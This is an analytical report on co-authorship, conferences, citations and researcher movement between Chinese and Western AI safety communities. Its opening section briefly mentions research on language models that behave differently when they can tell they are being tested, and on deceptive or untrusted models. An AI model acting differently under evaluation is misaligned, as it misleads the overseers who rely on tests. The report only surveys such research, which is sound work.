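# Research Ties Between Chinese and Western AI Safety Researchers

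## Who the researchers are and what counts as a tie

AI safety researchers in China and in Western countries write papers together, train at each other's universities, meet at conferences and sign joint statements, while their governments treat each other as rivals in AI. Western visa rules, export controls and security checks limit these ties, as do Chinese controls on travel abroad. Here, "Western" means working in North America, Europe, Australia or New Zealand, and "Chinese-affiliated" means working in mainland China; Hong Kong is labelled separately. The strength of the ties is hard to establish, partly because people mean different things by "AI safety" and "tie".

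### What AI safety research is

AI safety research is technical and closely related work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of control. Much of it is testing. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, give the example of SALAD-Bench, a Chinese test set that measures, among other things, whether a language model will help with chemical or biological weapons, cyber attacks or psychological manipulation. Some researchers study whether such tests are reliable. The Chinese paper *Evaluation Faking* (2025) examined whether models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, a question the American company Anthropic has also studied. Other researchers work on changing the model itself. In July 2026, for example, the firm AE Studio and Anthropic published a training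 method that confines hazardous knowledge to a separable part of the network, so that a developer can decide who gets access to it.

The boundaries of AI safety research are unclear, especially in Chinese, where one word, *anquan*, means both safety and security. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies to assess their systems mainly for politically sensitive output. Singer and colleagues call this concern "content security" and found that Chinese institutes test for it as well as for catastrophic risks, such as advice on making dangerous chemicals. Only the tests for catastrophic risks are AI safety research in the sense used here, so counting Chinese "AI safety" papers by their label alone would mix the two. Rather than relying on the label, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, include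 research in computer science, engineering, mathematics and similar fields that aims to make AI systems safer or to provide methods for governing them.

### Where people do the work

Western safety research goes on in companies, government institutes, universities and a good number of small independent organisations. The main ones are:

- Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test and align their own models and publish part of what they find.
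- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, for instance in biology and cyber attack.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is its American counterpart, formerly the US AI Safety Institute.
- The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how to build systems that stay responsive to what people want.
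- Mila, in Montreal, is an academic AI institute and a base of Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's best-known scientists.
- The University of Oxford has safety researchers in its engineering and computer science departments and a separate group on AI governance.
- METR measures what AI agents can do on their own.
- Apollo Research looks for deception in models.
- Redwood Research works on keeping control of models that nobody can fully trust.
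- Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London are shared workplaces where many of the smaller groups sit.

The Chinese list leans much more on universities and the state. Singer and colleagues describe most of these institutions:

- Tsinghua University, in Beijing, is the centre of the field; the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao leads its technical work and Xue Lan its policy work.
- The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences leads a Beijing laboratory for AI safety and "superalignment" together with Peking and Beijing Normal universities, according to Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*.
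- Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed institute whose main job is to support Chinese industry, but which also runs a widely used testing platform, OpenCompass, as IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* explains.
- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, another government-backed centre, evaluates models and holds a conference that has brought Chinese and Western safety researchers onto one panel.
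- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, evaluates models and has a leading role in an alliance of AI companies.
- The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, under the scientist Zeng Yi, appears to run safety tests on Chinese models.
- Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, tracks Chinese safety papers and rates the risks of leading models.
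- Among companies, ByteDance has a new safety department, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter, covered in October 2026, and Ant Group has worked with Tsinghua on a security framework for AI agents, as an earlier issue, *AI Safety in China #26*, reported.

Eight of the Chinese institutions launched a joint body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025. It calls itself China's version of an AI safety institute, but Singer and colleagues found few signs that it tests models or does other domestic work of its own. They found that its main function was to represent China abroad, and that its listed telephone number and address were both at Tsinghua. A British official looking for a Chinese counterpart therefore finds a network of professors and state researchers.

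*Nathan Goes to China*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast series whose host spent two weeks in the country in July 2026, reported that China has no equivalent of the American nonprofit sector, in which a few people with an unpopular idea and one rich donor can work for years outside any institution. The comparable Chinese researchers are academics on ordinary career tracks. This probably affects ties, because a professor who needs a promotion and a travel permit has more to lose from an awkward foreign contact than the staff of a Californian nonprofit do.

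The Chinese field has also grown fast. Concordia AI counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety (the risks of the most advanced systems) in the six months before *The State of AI Safety in China* came out in May 2024. By mid-2026, Concordia AI's database showed 50 to 60 a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution. The podcast's host guessed that the United States and other English-speaking countries produced between 50 and a few hundred a month.

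### The forms a tie can take

The easiest tie to count is co-authorship, meaning a paper with at least one Chinese-affiliated and one Western-affiliated author. Co-authors have usually shared data, code or at least a draft, though readers cannot tell from the title page how much each of them did. Joint projects are a wider category because they include shared tests, networks and laboratories that have not yet produced a paper. In 2025, for example, Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge inaugurated AIR Net, a research network on AI development and governance (Beijing Normal University, 2025).

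People also create ties between countries when they study or work abroad. A doctoral student who goes home after five years in California brings back methods and a reading list, and has former colleagues who will answer an email.

Conferences bring more people together for less time. CnAISDA held a closed-door session on AI safety in Shanghai on 18 July 2026, and Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) puts attendance at more than 70, including delegation members from the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. That figure combines Chinese and foreign guests, so it doesn't show how many Westerners came. Other meetings take place in Western countries. Tsinghua University's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025 Opens* (2025) reports that Tsinghua co-hosted a forum on AI cooperation and governance in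 Melbourne in November 2025 with the local university and partners from Singapore and Hong Kong. In a dialogue, by contrast, a small group usually sets out to agree on something, as Chinese and Western scientists did in the 2026 London declaration of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS).

Researchers can also build on each other's published work without meeting. In July 2026, the host of The Cognitive Revolution attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua, where speakers' slides showed the logos of Apollo Research, METR, Redwood Research and the UK institute as prior work and inspiration. Speakers named Constellation and LISA as models for the hub. He also learned that a large Chinese technology company has an AI agent read American safety discussions and write a report on them every day, but he had promised not to name his contacts, so nobody can check this. He could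 find no English-language coverage of the launch. Based on this one well-connected visitor's account, Chinese researchers seem to pay more attention to Western work than Western researchers pay to Chinese work.

Similar work is weaker evidence of a tie than it looks. At another event that month, a Chinese speaker presented a way to isolate hazardous knowledge in a "mixture of experts", a model made of many sub-networks, only a few of which run at a time. A developer could then switch off or delete the harmful ones. The idea closely resembles the AE Studio and Anthropic method. The podcast's host thought it was an independent discovery, but he could not find a written version. Without a reference list, we can't tell whether the Chinese team had read the American work.

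### Coordination and collaboration

Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation into coordination and collaboration, though they concede that scholars do not agree on how to use these words. In coordination, parties acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals, which each then pursues independently. Their example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union reaffirmed that they wanted to guide AI towards beneficial uses but did not set up a joint effort to do so. In collaboration, parties work together on a shared goal, as the American and British AI safety institutes did in a joint testing exercise that the paper cites.

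The testing exercise was between two close allies, so it is weak evidence of what rivals can manage. An example of coordination that includes China is the declaration it signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* recounts that the signatories resolved to support an inclusive international network of research on frontier AI safety. They did not have to run experiments with each other. A co-authored paper is plainly collaboration. AIR Net is harder to classify, because an opening ceremony and a joint statement amount to coordination, and the network becomes a collaboration only once its members do research together. A signed statement alone therefore does not prove that Chinese and Western scientists "work together".

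### Workplace and origin

Co-authorship ties depend on researchers' affiliations, not their birthplaces. Suppose a researcher named Chen Lan grows up in Wuhan and takes her first degree at Peking University. She is then both Chinese-born and Chinese-affiliated. When she starts a doctorate at Berkeley in 2019, she becomes Western-affiliated but is still Chinese-born. Her papers with her American supervisor would not count as ties, but a paper with an old classmate in Beijing would.

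In 2024 Chen joins a company laboratory in San Francisco that publishes little, so she nearly disappears from the publication record, though anyone who tracks careers can still find her. Two years later she takes a post in Shanghai and finishes a paper with her old supervisor. The paper counts as a tie between China and the United States, even though they did most of the work in the same building in Berkeley.

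Different rules also depend on different facts about her. The American Entity List restricts exports to named organisations, so its effect on her depends on where she works. A visa officer looks at her passport, which may differ from her country of birth. Saying that a rule affects "Chinese researchers" therefore doesn't specify which researchers it affects.

Researchers born outside China also move there from the West, so a Chinese affiliation does not always indicate Chinese origin. The founding board of the Tsinghua safety hub includes a European professor who is relocating to Beijing. Outside AI safety, the Nobel laureate chemist Omar Yaghi left Berkeley for Tsinghua in July 2026 (The Wire China, 2026). Studies that treat a Chinese first degree as a sign of Chinese origin classify most such cases correctly, but they miss people who left China before university.

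### What the evidence can detect

| Kind of evidence | What one can learn from it | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publication records | How often people at Chinese and Western institutions sign the same paper, and whose work they cite | Contact that leads to no paper; who did what; where the authors grew up |
| Career tracking | Where people studied, where they work now, who went back | Whether those who moved still work with former colleagues |
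| Studies of policy effects | How papers or moves changed after a new rule, ideally against a group outside its reach | People who never applied; effects in a field too small for the statistics |
| Legal texts | What a rule forbids, and to whom | How cautiously universities and individuals apply it |
| Press reports on Chinese controls | That particular restrictions or refusals occurred | How common they are |
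| Conference records | Who submitted, who came, whom the organisers excluded | What people discussed, and whether anything followed |
| Case reports of joint research | How one project worked in detail | How typical it was; projects that failed quietly |
| Dialogue records | What the participants were willing to sign | Whether anyone acted differently afterwards |
| Risk analyses | How a joint project could leak secrets or advance a rival's technology | How often that has happened |

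Counting rules matter even for co-authorship, the simplest kind of tie. Bucknall and colleagues chart AI safety papers that American researchers wrote with foreign co-authors, assigning countries by institution. A paper with authors in the United States, China and Britain counts once for China and once for Britain, so adding up the countries would overstate the number of international papers.

A bigger difficulty is that much of the available data covers AI research as a whole, of which safety is a small part. Safety researchers may have more ties than other AI researchers, because they worry about harms that cross borders, or fewer, because some of their work touches on weapons and cyber attacks. Figures for all of AI therefore support only a rough guess about safety research.

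### The political setting at the end of 2026

The American and Chinese leaders ended 2026 on warmer terms than their countries' trade rules would suggest. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) described hand-holding and a brief hug, but also unsettled disputes, including over AI chips and export controls. The two governments had agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for incidents. After Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At the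 same summit, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could hold the technology back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought that new American curbs on AI chips, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington would test the warmer relations. China has also introduced new export controls on AI. Concordia AI's newsletter analysed them in late October, and its writers did not expect them to end the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

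## Publication records: how often they write together and cite each other

### Joint papers on AI safety

Bucknall and colleagues give the most direct count of ties in AI safety by charting American researchers' foreign co-authors. China overtook the UK as the Americans' largest foreign partner in 2017 and was still the largest in 2022, the last year with complete data. But most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

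The chart's numbers come from *CAT*, the Emerging Technology Observatory's online tracker of AI research by country. The observatory (ETO) is a project of a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. Since December 2024 it has also published its joint-paper counts as a dataset, with AI safety as a separate field. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the dataset leaves out any pair of countries with fewer than 25 joint papers in a year, because errors in matching authors to countries could distort numbers that small. So it probably can't show whether researchers in New Zealand or Portugal, for example, write safety papers with Chinese colleagues.

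China ranks first partly because it produces so many papers. For 2019 to 2024, ETO counted 11,829 English-language safety articles with an author in the United States, 6,772 with one in China and 2,471 with one in Britain. Chinese output grew by 365% over the period and American output by 66%. Because China produces almost three times as many safety papers as Britain, it would supply more co-authors for Americans than Britain does even if Americans picked their partners at random.

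The ranking also depends on how ETO defines safety. ETO wrote the definition with the Georgetown centre's analysts and refined it over several rounds as staff used it to label articles. It then trained a machine-learning model to find matching articles among hundreds of millions. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* calls the definition very broad and acknowledges that the model sometimes includes articles that don't belong. The broad definition makes the count much larger. ETO's Chinese total averages 94 articles a month over six years, most of which produced fewer articles than 2024, while *The State of AI Safety in China* counts nearly 15 frontier safety papers a month. Most of the American–Chinese papers in the chart are therefore probably not about the catastrophic risks of the most advanced systems.

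ETO's totals have also shifted between releases. In the earlier release, ETO counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, 30% of them (roughly 13,500) with American authors. The newer American total is 11,829, though it ought to be higher because it covers 2019 to 2024, when Americans were publishing more. ETO has presumably changed its sources, its model or how it assigns countries, so a rise or fall between releases may not reflect a change in what researchers did.

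The ranking of country pairs is different in research on bias in AI. *Whose fairness?* (2026) lists 29 joint American–British papers, 17 American–Canadian, 14 American–German and only 13 American–Chinese. Most people would class this work as AI ethics, but a broad definition of safety can easily include some of it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) reports that more than 80% of collaborations stay within either the safety or the ethics community. If a classifier merges the two, American–Chinese work could rise in one and fall in the other without any change in the total.

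### Joint papers in AI as a whole

Data on AI in general are much richer, and China is America's top partner in all the raw totals. *AI entanglements*, a report from the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, cites a count of 64,325 American–Chinese AI papers from 2010 to 2021, nearly three times the figure for the next pair, the United States and Britain. The research-data company Digital Science used a different database, covering 2000 to 2024, and found that China was the strongest AI collaborator of each of the United States, Britain and the European Union (Ellis 2025, *New report shows China dominates in AI research*).

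Growth had slowed by the early 2020s. ETO found that joint American–Chinese AI papers rose by only about 3% from 2020 to 2021, while Japanese government analysts, using different data, found that joint papers across all fields fell by 5% that year.

The magazine WIRED counted papers with both American and Chinese institutions at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. It found 134 among 4,497 papers in 2024 and 141 among 5,290 in 2025. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) gave the share as about 3%. More exactly, it fell from 2.98% to 2.67%, because joint papers rose by 5% while the conference grew by 18%. With counts this small, the difference could easily be chance, so the figures show that joint work continued but aren't good evidence that its share declined.

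Three per cent is low partly because most papers have no foreign co-author at all. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024. They found that American–Chinese work made up about 12.4% of international collaboration, and that the international share of papers peaked between 2015 and 2019. Part of any recent dip in American–Chinese work may therefore reflect a wider decline in international co-authorship.

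Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of Technology Sydney, took a longer view. They analysed 1.4 million AI publications from the Web of Science, a commercial index of research papers, and divided the period into four phases:

- From 2000 to 2009, Western countries led a network with a single centre.
- From 2010 to 2016, China rose and became a second centre.
- From 2017 to 2021, collaboration peaked while political strain grew.
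- From 2022 to 2025, the network began to split into two camps, which they call "strategic bifurcation".

In their analysis, China publishes the most, while the United States still has more influence over the structure of the network. They increasingly attribute the changes to political interventions and industrial strategy. Matching dates are weak evidence for that explanation, and studies that compare affected researchers with unaffected ones can test it better. The findings for the latest phase are the least reliable because databases take years to become complete. Bucknall and colleagues dropped 2023 and 2024 from their chart for that reason.

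### Europe and Australia

MERICS found 36,951 English-language AI papers from 2017 to 2022 with at least one author in Europe and one in mainland China or Hong Kong. British institutions contributed to about 47% of these papers and German ones to about 12%.

British researchers depend on British-Chinese collaboration much more than Chinese researchers do. Papers with Chinese co-authors grew from 11% of British AI papers in 2017 to 21% in 2021, while papers with British co-authors averaged 3% of China's English-language AI papers. The share across all Chinese AI research is lower than 3%, because about 80% of Chinese papers in 2020 appeared only in Chinese-language journals, usually without foreign authors.

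According to MERICS, many of the "European" authors are probably Chinese nationals doing doctorates or postdoctoral work in Europe, though it did not count them. Britain is the top European destination for Chinese students. If MERICS is right, some of the British growth comes from students who kept writing with their old departments after they moved. Those ties could shrink quickly if fewer students came.

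The ties also rest on fewer people than the totals suggest. Most of the joint papers came from contacts between individuals and small groups, without a formal partnership between their institutions. In Germany, the Technical University of Munich had 1,348 papers with Chinese partners, more than twice as many as the next university, while 370 of the 527 German institutions with any such papers had fewer than ten. About half of the European–Chinese papers named a funder, and 80% of those had Chinese funding. Chinese institutions controlled by the military or closely tied to it took part in 16,386 papers, or 44%. MERICS did not count safety research separately, so these proportions can't be applied to it directly.

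ETO's *Singapore's no exception* reported that by 2021, Australian researchers were writing more AI papers with Chinese colleagues than with American ones.

MERICS found that European–Chinese papers attract more citations than European papers in general, though co-authored papers tend to be cited more regardless of the countries involved. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 350,000 AI scientists and 5 million papers and found that American and Chinese research has more impact when the two countries work together.

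### More joint papers, but fewer than chance predicts

The number of papers two countries write together tends to rise when both publish more, whatever their researchers think of each other. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) therefore compares the actual number with the number expected if countries were paired at random. It uses almost 2 million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021, from the open database OpenAlex, and another 1.2 million papers that cite them.

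Such a random comparison is called a null model. Gallo and colleagues built theirs separately for each year:

1. They linked two countries whenever researchers in both had signed the same paper, and gave the link a weight equal to the number of joint papers.
2. For each country they noted how many partner countries it had and how many joint papers it had in total.
3. They worked out the most random set of networks in which every country keeps those two totals on average. (The technical term is "maximum entropy".)
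4. They drew 500 networks from that set. The average weight of the American–Chinese link across the 500 is the expected number of joint papers.
5. They subtracted the expected number from the observed one and divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the link varied across the random networks. The result is a z-score: z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation.

An example with invented numbers and a simpler rule shows why this matters. Suppose every paper has authors in exactly two countries, and country A's papers are split among the other countries in proportion to each one's number of international papers.

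| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International papers of country A | 100 | 400 |
| International papers of country B | 100 | 400 |
| International papers of all others, added up | 900 | 1,200 |
| A–B papers expected by chance | 10 | 100 |
| A–B papers observed | 10 | 60 |

In year 1, B has 100 of the 1,000 international papers outside A, so the number of joint papers expected by chance is a tenth of A's 100, or 10. In year 2, B has 400 of 1,600, so the expected number is a quarter of A's 400, or 100. The observed number rises from 10 to 60, and B's share of A's international papers rises from 10% to 15%, but the observed number goes from equal to the expected number to 40% below it. If the random networks had a standard deviation of 20, the z-score in year 2 would be (60 − 100) / 20 = −2.

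Gallo and colleagues found this pattern between the United States and China. Researchers in the two countries have written more AI papers together than those in any other pair of countries since 2008, and the number has kept rising. But the expected number was larger, and the gap widened between 2000 and 2021.

The main model's z-scores need careful reading because its formula gives a heavily used link a standard deviation about as large as its expected value. The invented pair would then score −0.4 instead of −2, and no pair could score much below −1 even if it almost stopped writing together. Gallo and colleagues recognised that the model produces too much variation, and when they corrected for it, the American–Chinese gap became more significant. The gap also widened when they repeatedly swapped the ends of two links, which keeps each country's number of joint papers unchanged, so it doesn't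 depend on one choice of model.

They conclude that the two countries are "holding back" on collaboration, but the data don't establish that. The gap was already growing in the 2000s, long before the American crackdown on research ties began in 2018. Most of the biggest producers of AI research are also drifting apart from one another, including leading European countries such as France and Germany, which don't regard each other as security threats. Large countries may simply have enough good partners at home. Rivalry could still have added to the American–Chinese gap, but this method can't separate the two explanations.

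The results for other countries depend more on the method. In the main model, Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, while France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both. Gallo and colleagues call the second group bridges between the two poles. But with the swapping method, no country moved closer to both. The researchers trust that method less because nobody knows how many swaps are enough, but the finding that some countries act as bridges is still tentative.

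The British result is compatible with MERICS's finding that the Chinese share of British AI papers almost doubled in four years. China's international work grew so fast that British researchers could write many more papers with Chinese partners and still write fewer than chance would predict, as country A did in the example. The share is the figure to use for estimating how much British research would suffer from a break with China. The comparison with chance is more useful for judging whether the two countries' researchers favour or avoid each other, and the raw count gives the number of projects that a new rule could disrupt.

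The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, uses a simpler correction for size in *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*. It divides the number of papers two countries wrote together by the geometric mean of their total outputs, which is the square root of the product of the two totals. ASPI gives a joint paper less weight if it also has authors from other countries, whereas ETO counts such a paper in full for every pair of countries.

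*Whose fairness?* includes 389 AI bias papers from the United States, 79 from Britain and 60 from China. Without the weighting, the formula gives an American–British score of 29 / √(389 × 79), or 0.17, and an American–Chinese score of 13 / √(389 × 60), or 0.09. Relative to the size of each country's field, Americans wrote with British researchers about twice as often as with Chinese researchers.

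ASPI applied its measure to more than 7 million papers on 74 critical technologies, of which AI is only a part. American–Chinese collaboration peaked in 2019 and, when corrected for size, has been gradually falling back towards its 2005 level. In 2016, nearly half of China's international collaborations involved American scientists; by the time of the analysis, the share had fallen to just over a quarter.

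The 2019 peak in ASPI's data and the gap that Gallo and colleagues saw widening from the 2000s can both be real, because the two teams cover different fields and compare joint papers with different totals. ASPI uses each country's whole output, including papers with no foreign author, while Gallo and colleagues use only its international work. When researchers in both countries become more international in general, their joint papers can make up a larger share of everything they publish but still be fewer than their growing number of foreign contacts would predict.

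No one has published a comparable calculation for AI safety. Bucknall's chart supports the claim that China is America's largest partner in the field, at least up to 2022, but it doesn't show that American and Chinese safety researchers are unusually close.

### Ideas that travel without joint work

Citations give a rough measure of how much researchers learn from the papers of people they may not know. Gallo and colleagues ran the same test on citations. American and Chinese AI researchers have cited each other more than researchers from any other pair of countries since 2008, and the number keeps growing, but again it falls further and further below the number expected by chance. The gap could mean either that they overlook each other's work or that they have more to cite at home.

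Chinese safety papers are often cited. In ETO's tables, Tsinghua University had 145 of the most-cited safety articles from 2019 to 2024, more than any other institution, while Carnegie Mellon had 126. But American safety articles averaged 48 citations and Chinese ones 36. The tables don't show where the citations came from, so Tsinghua's may have come mostly from researchers in China.

Chinese and American researchers also use each other's models. WIRED analysed NeurIPS papers and found, as The Deep View reported, that more than 100 from Chinese institutions made significant use of Llama, a model family from the American company Meta. More than 60 papers with American authors made significant use of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Both families are open-weight, so neither side needed to contact the other or get permission. This also lets safety researchers in Beijing and Berkeley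 test the same system and compare results without a joint project.

Western writing about AI risk reaches a wider Chinese public than the research papers do. For AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), a fellow of the Centre for the Governance of AI collected 61 mainland sources that discussed four essays:

- *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues for a huge American programme to stay ahead in AI.
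- *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states could deter each other from building superintelligence.
- *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, imagines an American–Chinese race towards it.
- *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, sets out the main risks of powerful AI and possible defences.

The last two attracted the most coverage, with more than 20 Chinese articles each and probably over a million readers. *Superintelligence Strategy* had only six. Technology and finance outlets and popular accounts on the messaging service WeChat published most of this coverage, while state-affiliated bodies discussed the essays only a few times.

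The fellow describes the coverage as serious and sympathetic, but the evidence for "sympathetic" is weaker, since 85% of the sources took no position on what they summarised. Only 43% mentioned American–Chinese competition, although all four essays discuss it at length. The share was 60% for *AI 2027* and 18% for Amodei's essay. One headhunting firm's translation replaced the Chinese Communist Party with "large state entities". The fellow thinks that writers and editors probably censored themselves, because the original essays are freely available in China and some sources did discuss the sensitive passages.

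The fellow concludes from this that Chinese participants in diplomatic dialogues who have a technical background will already know the main Western arguments about advanced AI, so meetings could move quickly to concrete rules. That's plausible, but the people who attend such meetings are not the same as the audience for technology news, and what they have read may differ from the original. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published an almost complete translation of Amodei's essay that left out the paragraph singling out the Communist Party as a threat. Someone who had read only that version would know about the other dangers Amodei describes but not that Amodei considers the Communist Party one of them.

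## Career tracking: Chinese-born researchers in Western universities and AI laboratories

Researchers who have worked in the same laboratory usually know unpublished details of each other's work. Most researchers who have worked in both China and the West are Chinese-born, so several groups have tried to count Chinese-born researchers in the West and find out how many return to China. Their studies cover AI research in general, and none reports safety researchers separately.

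### How tracking studies work

MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, set the pattern with its Global AI Talent Tracker. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* starts from three questions: where top AI researchers come from, where they work, and what path they took in between. The method has four steps:

1. Take the papers that a selective conference accepted in one year. MacroPolo used NeurIPS, which accepted 21.6% of submissions in 2019.
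2. Draw a random sample of papers and list every author.
3. Look up each author's first degree, graduate degree and current employer on personal websites and LinkedIn.
4. Treat the country of the first degree as the author's origin, and compare it with the country where the author works now.

MacroPolo sampled 175 of the 1,428 papers from NeurIPS 2019 and traced 675 authors. It repeated the study for 2022. Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, then took over the series and covered NeurIPS 2025 in *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026.

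| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Working in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The table combines MacroPolo's results for 2019 with Carnegie China's for the later years, and the two sources don't match perfectly. MacroPolo's figures for 2022 were 42% working in the United States and 28% in China, so the American share has fallen since then by either 8 or 12 points, depending on which source's 2022 figure is used. The sampling also changed. Carnegie China traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 NeurIPS authors, using career histories that researchers enter themselves on OpenReview, the conference's submission site. AI tools processed the histories and people checked the results, as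 Stan explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026). This sample is far larger than MacroPolo's, but authors who keep a complete profile may differ from those who don't.

*The Economist*'s separate analysis of NeurIPS 2025 put the share of authors who started in China at 51%, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a *Washington Post* article by Damien Ma, one of the two researchers behind the Carnegie China study. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nearly 70% of the authors with Chinese first degrees had remained in China, almost exactly Carnegie China's figure. The share who stay in China therefore looks reliable, but the share who come from China is uncertain by several percentage points.

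Carnegie China also reports that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures compare where researchers took their first degree with where they work now, so they include moves made decades ago, not just those made in 2025. Of the 10,280 authors in the sample, about 1,340 took their first degree in the United States and about 3,500 work there now, a difference close to the reported gain.

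The number of Chinese-born researchers abroad can grow even as the share who leave China falls. In 2022, 43% of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees worked outside China, and those abroad made up about 20% of all authors (0.43 × 0.46). By 2025 only 31% worked outside China, but those abroad still made up about 18% of all authors (0.31 × 0.57). NeurIPS went from 2,671 accepted papers to 5,823 over the same period, so the number of Chinese-trained authors working abroad roughly doubled, though some were probably abroad already and hadn't published at NeurIPS before.

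The share of sampled authors at US institutions who had Chinese first degrees rose from 27% in 2019 to 38% in 2022. The 2022 figure comes from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Carnegie China found a further rise of four percentage points by 2025.

### Those who were already in the United States

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up on the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 conference sample who had Chinese first degrees and were at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had left for Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.

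The result fits earlier data. A study of the period up to 2018 by CSET, the Georgetown University centre behind ETO, found that nine out of ten Chinese nationals who finished AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years. However, many people had expected the rate to fall after 2018, when visa trouble and criminal cases against Chinese-born scientists made American careers less secure. Sheehan told KrASIA that the United States' success in keeping these researchers was "honestly quite surprising".

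With a sample of only 100 people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 92% by chance alone. These were also elite researchers who had established themselves in the United States before relations got much worse. A more awkward problem is that Sheehan and Zhuang define a US institution by its headquarters, so a researcher at an American company's laboratory in Beijing could count as having "stayed" in the United States without living there. They don't report how many cases like this there were.

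Of the ten who left, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top Chinese universities. Prominent people like these attract most of the press coverage, which can make returning look more common than it is. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number of AI researchers going back to China. That may well be right for 2026, since Sheehan and Zhuang's data stop in 2025, but the number of returns can grow while a large majority still stay.

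### DeepSeek's authors

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, started instead with a Chinese company, DeepSeek, whose R1 model had startled American investors in January 2025. They collected the names on DeepSeek's first five papers and looked up the authors' past affiliations in OpenAlex. Of the 201 authors with usable records, 111 had never had an affiliation outside China. Only 49 had ever had a US affiliation, 31 of them for a single year.

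Most of the 49 ended up in China. Nineteen had started there, gone abroad and come back; another 11 had started in the United States and moved to China. Only seven had gone from China to the United States and stayed. Zegart and Johnston conclude that American institutions train Chinese researchers and then fail to keep them.

The sample can't support that conclusion. A Chinese student who took a doctorate at Stanford and then spent ten years at Google would have had no reason to co-author a DeepSeek paper, so the study leaves out almost everyone who stayed. It is good evidence about where one leading Chinese company recruits. Sheehan and Zhuang's design is much better for measuring a return rate, because they picked their researchers before anyone knew who would leave.

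Some of the foreign careers are probably not real either. The records list Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka among the current employers of DeepSeek's authors, which suggests that OpenAlex merged people who share a name. Minghua Zhang, one of the most experienced "returnees", is listed at Stony Brook University, where an atmospheric scientist has the same name. The records also show DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the United States, although he is known to have studied and built his businesses in Hangzhou. A paper by someone else with the same name would typically appear as one year in the United States, the most common kind of American experience in the study. These errors exaggerate foreign experience, so the share of authors who trained and worked entirely in China is, if anything, higher than the study's main finding of over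 half.

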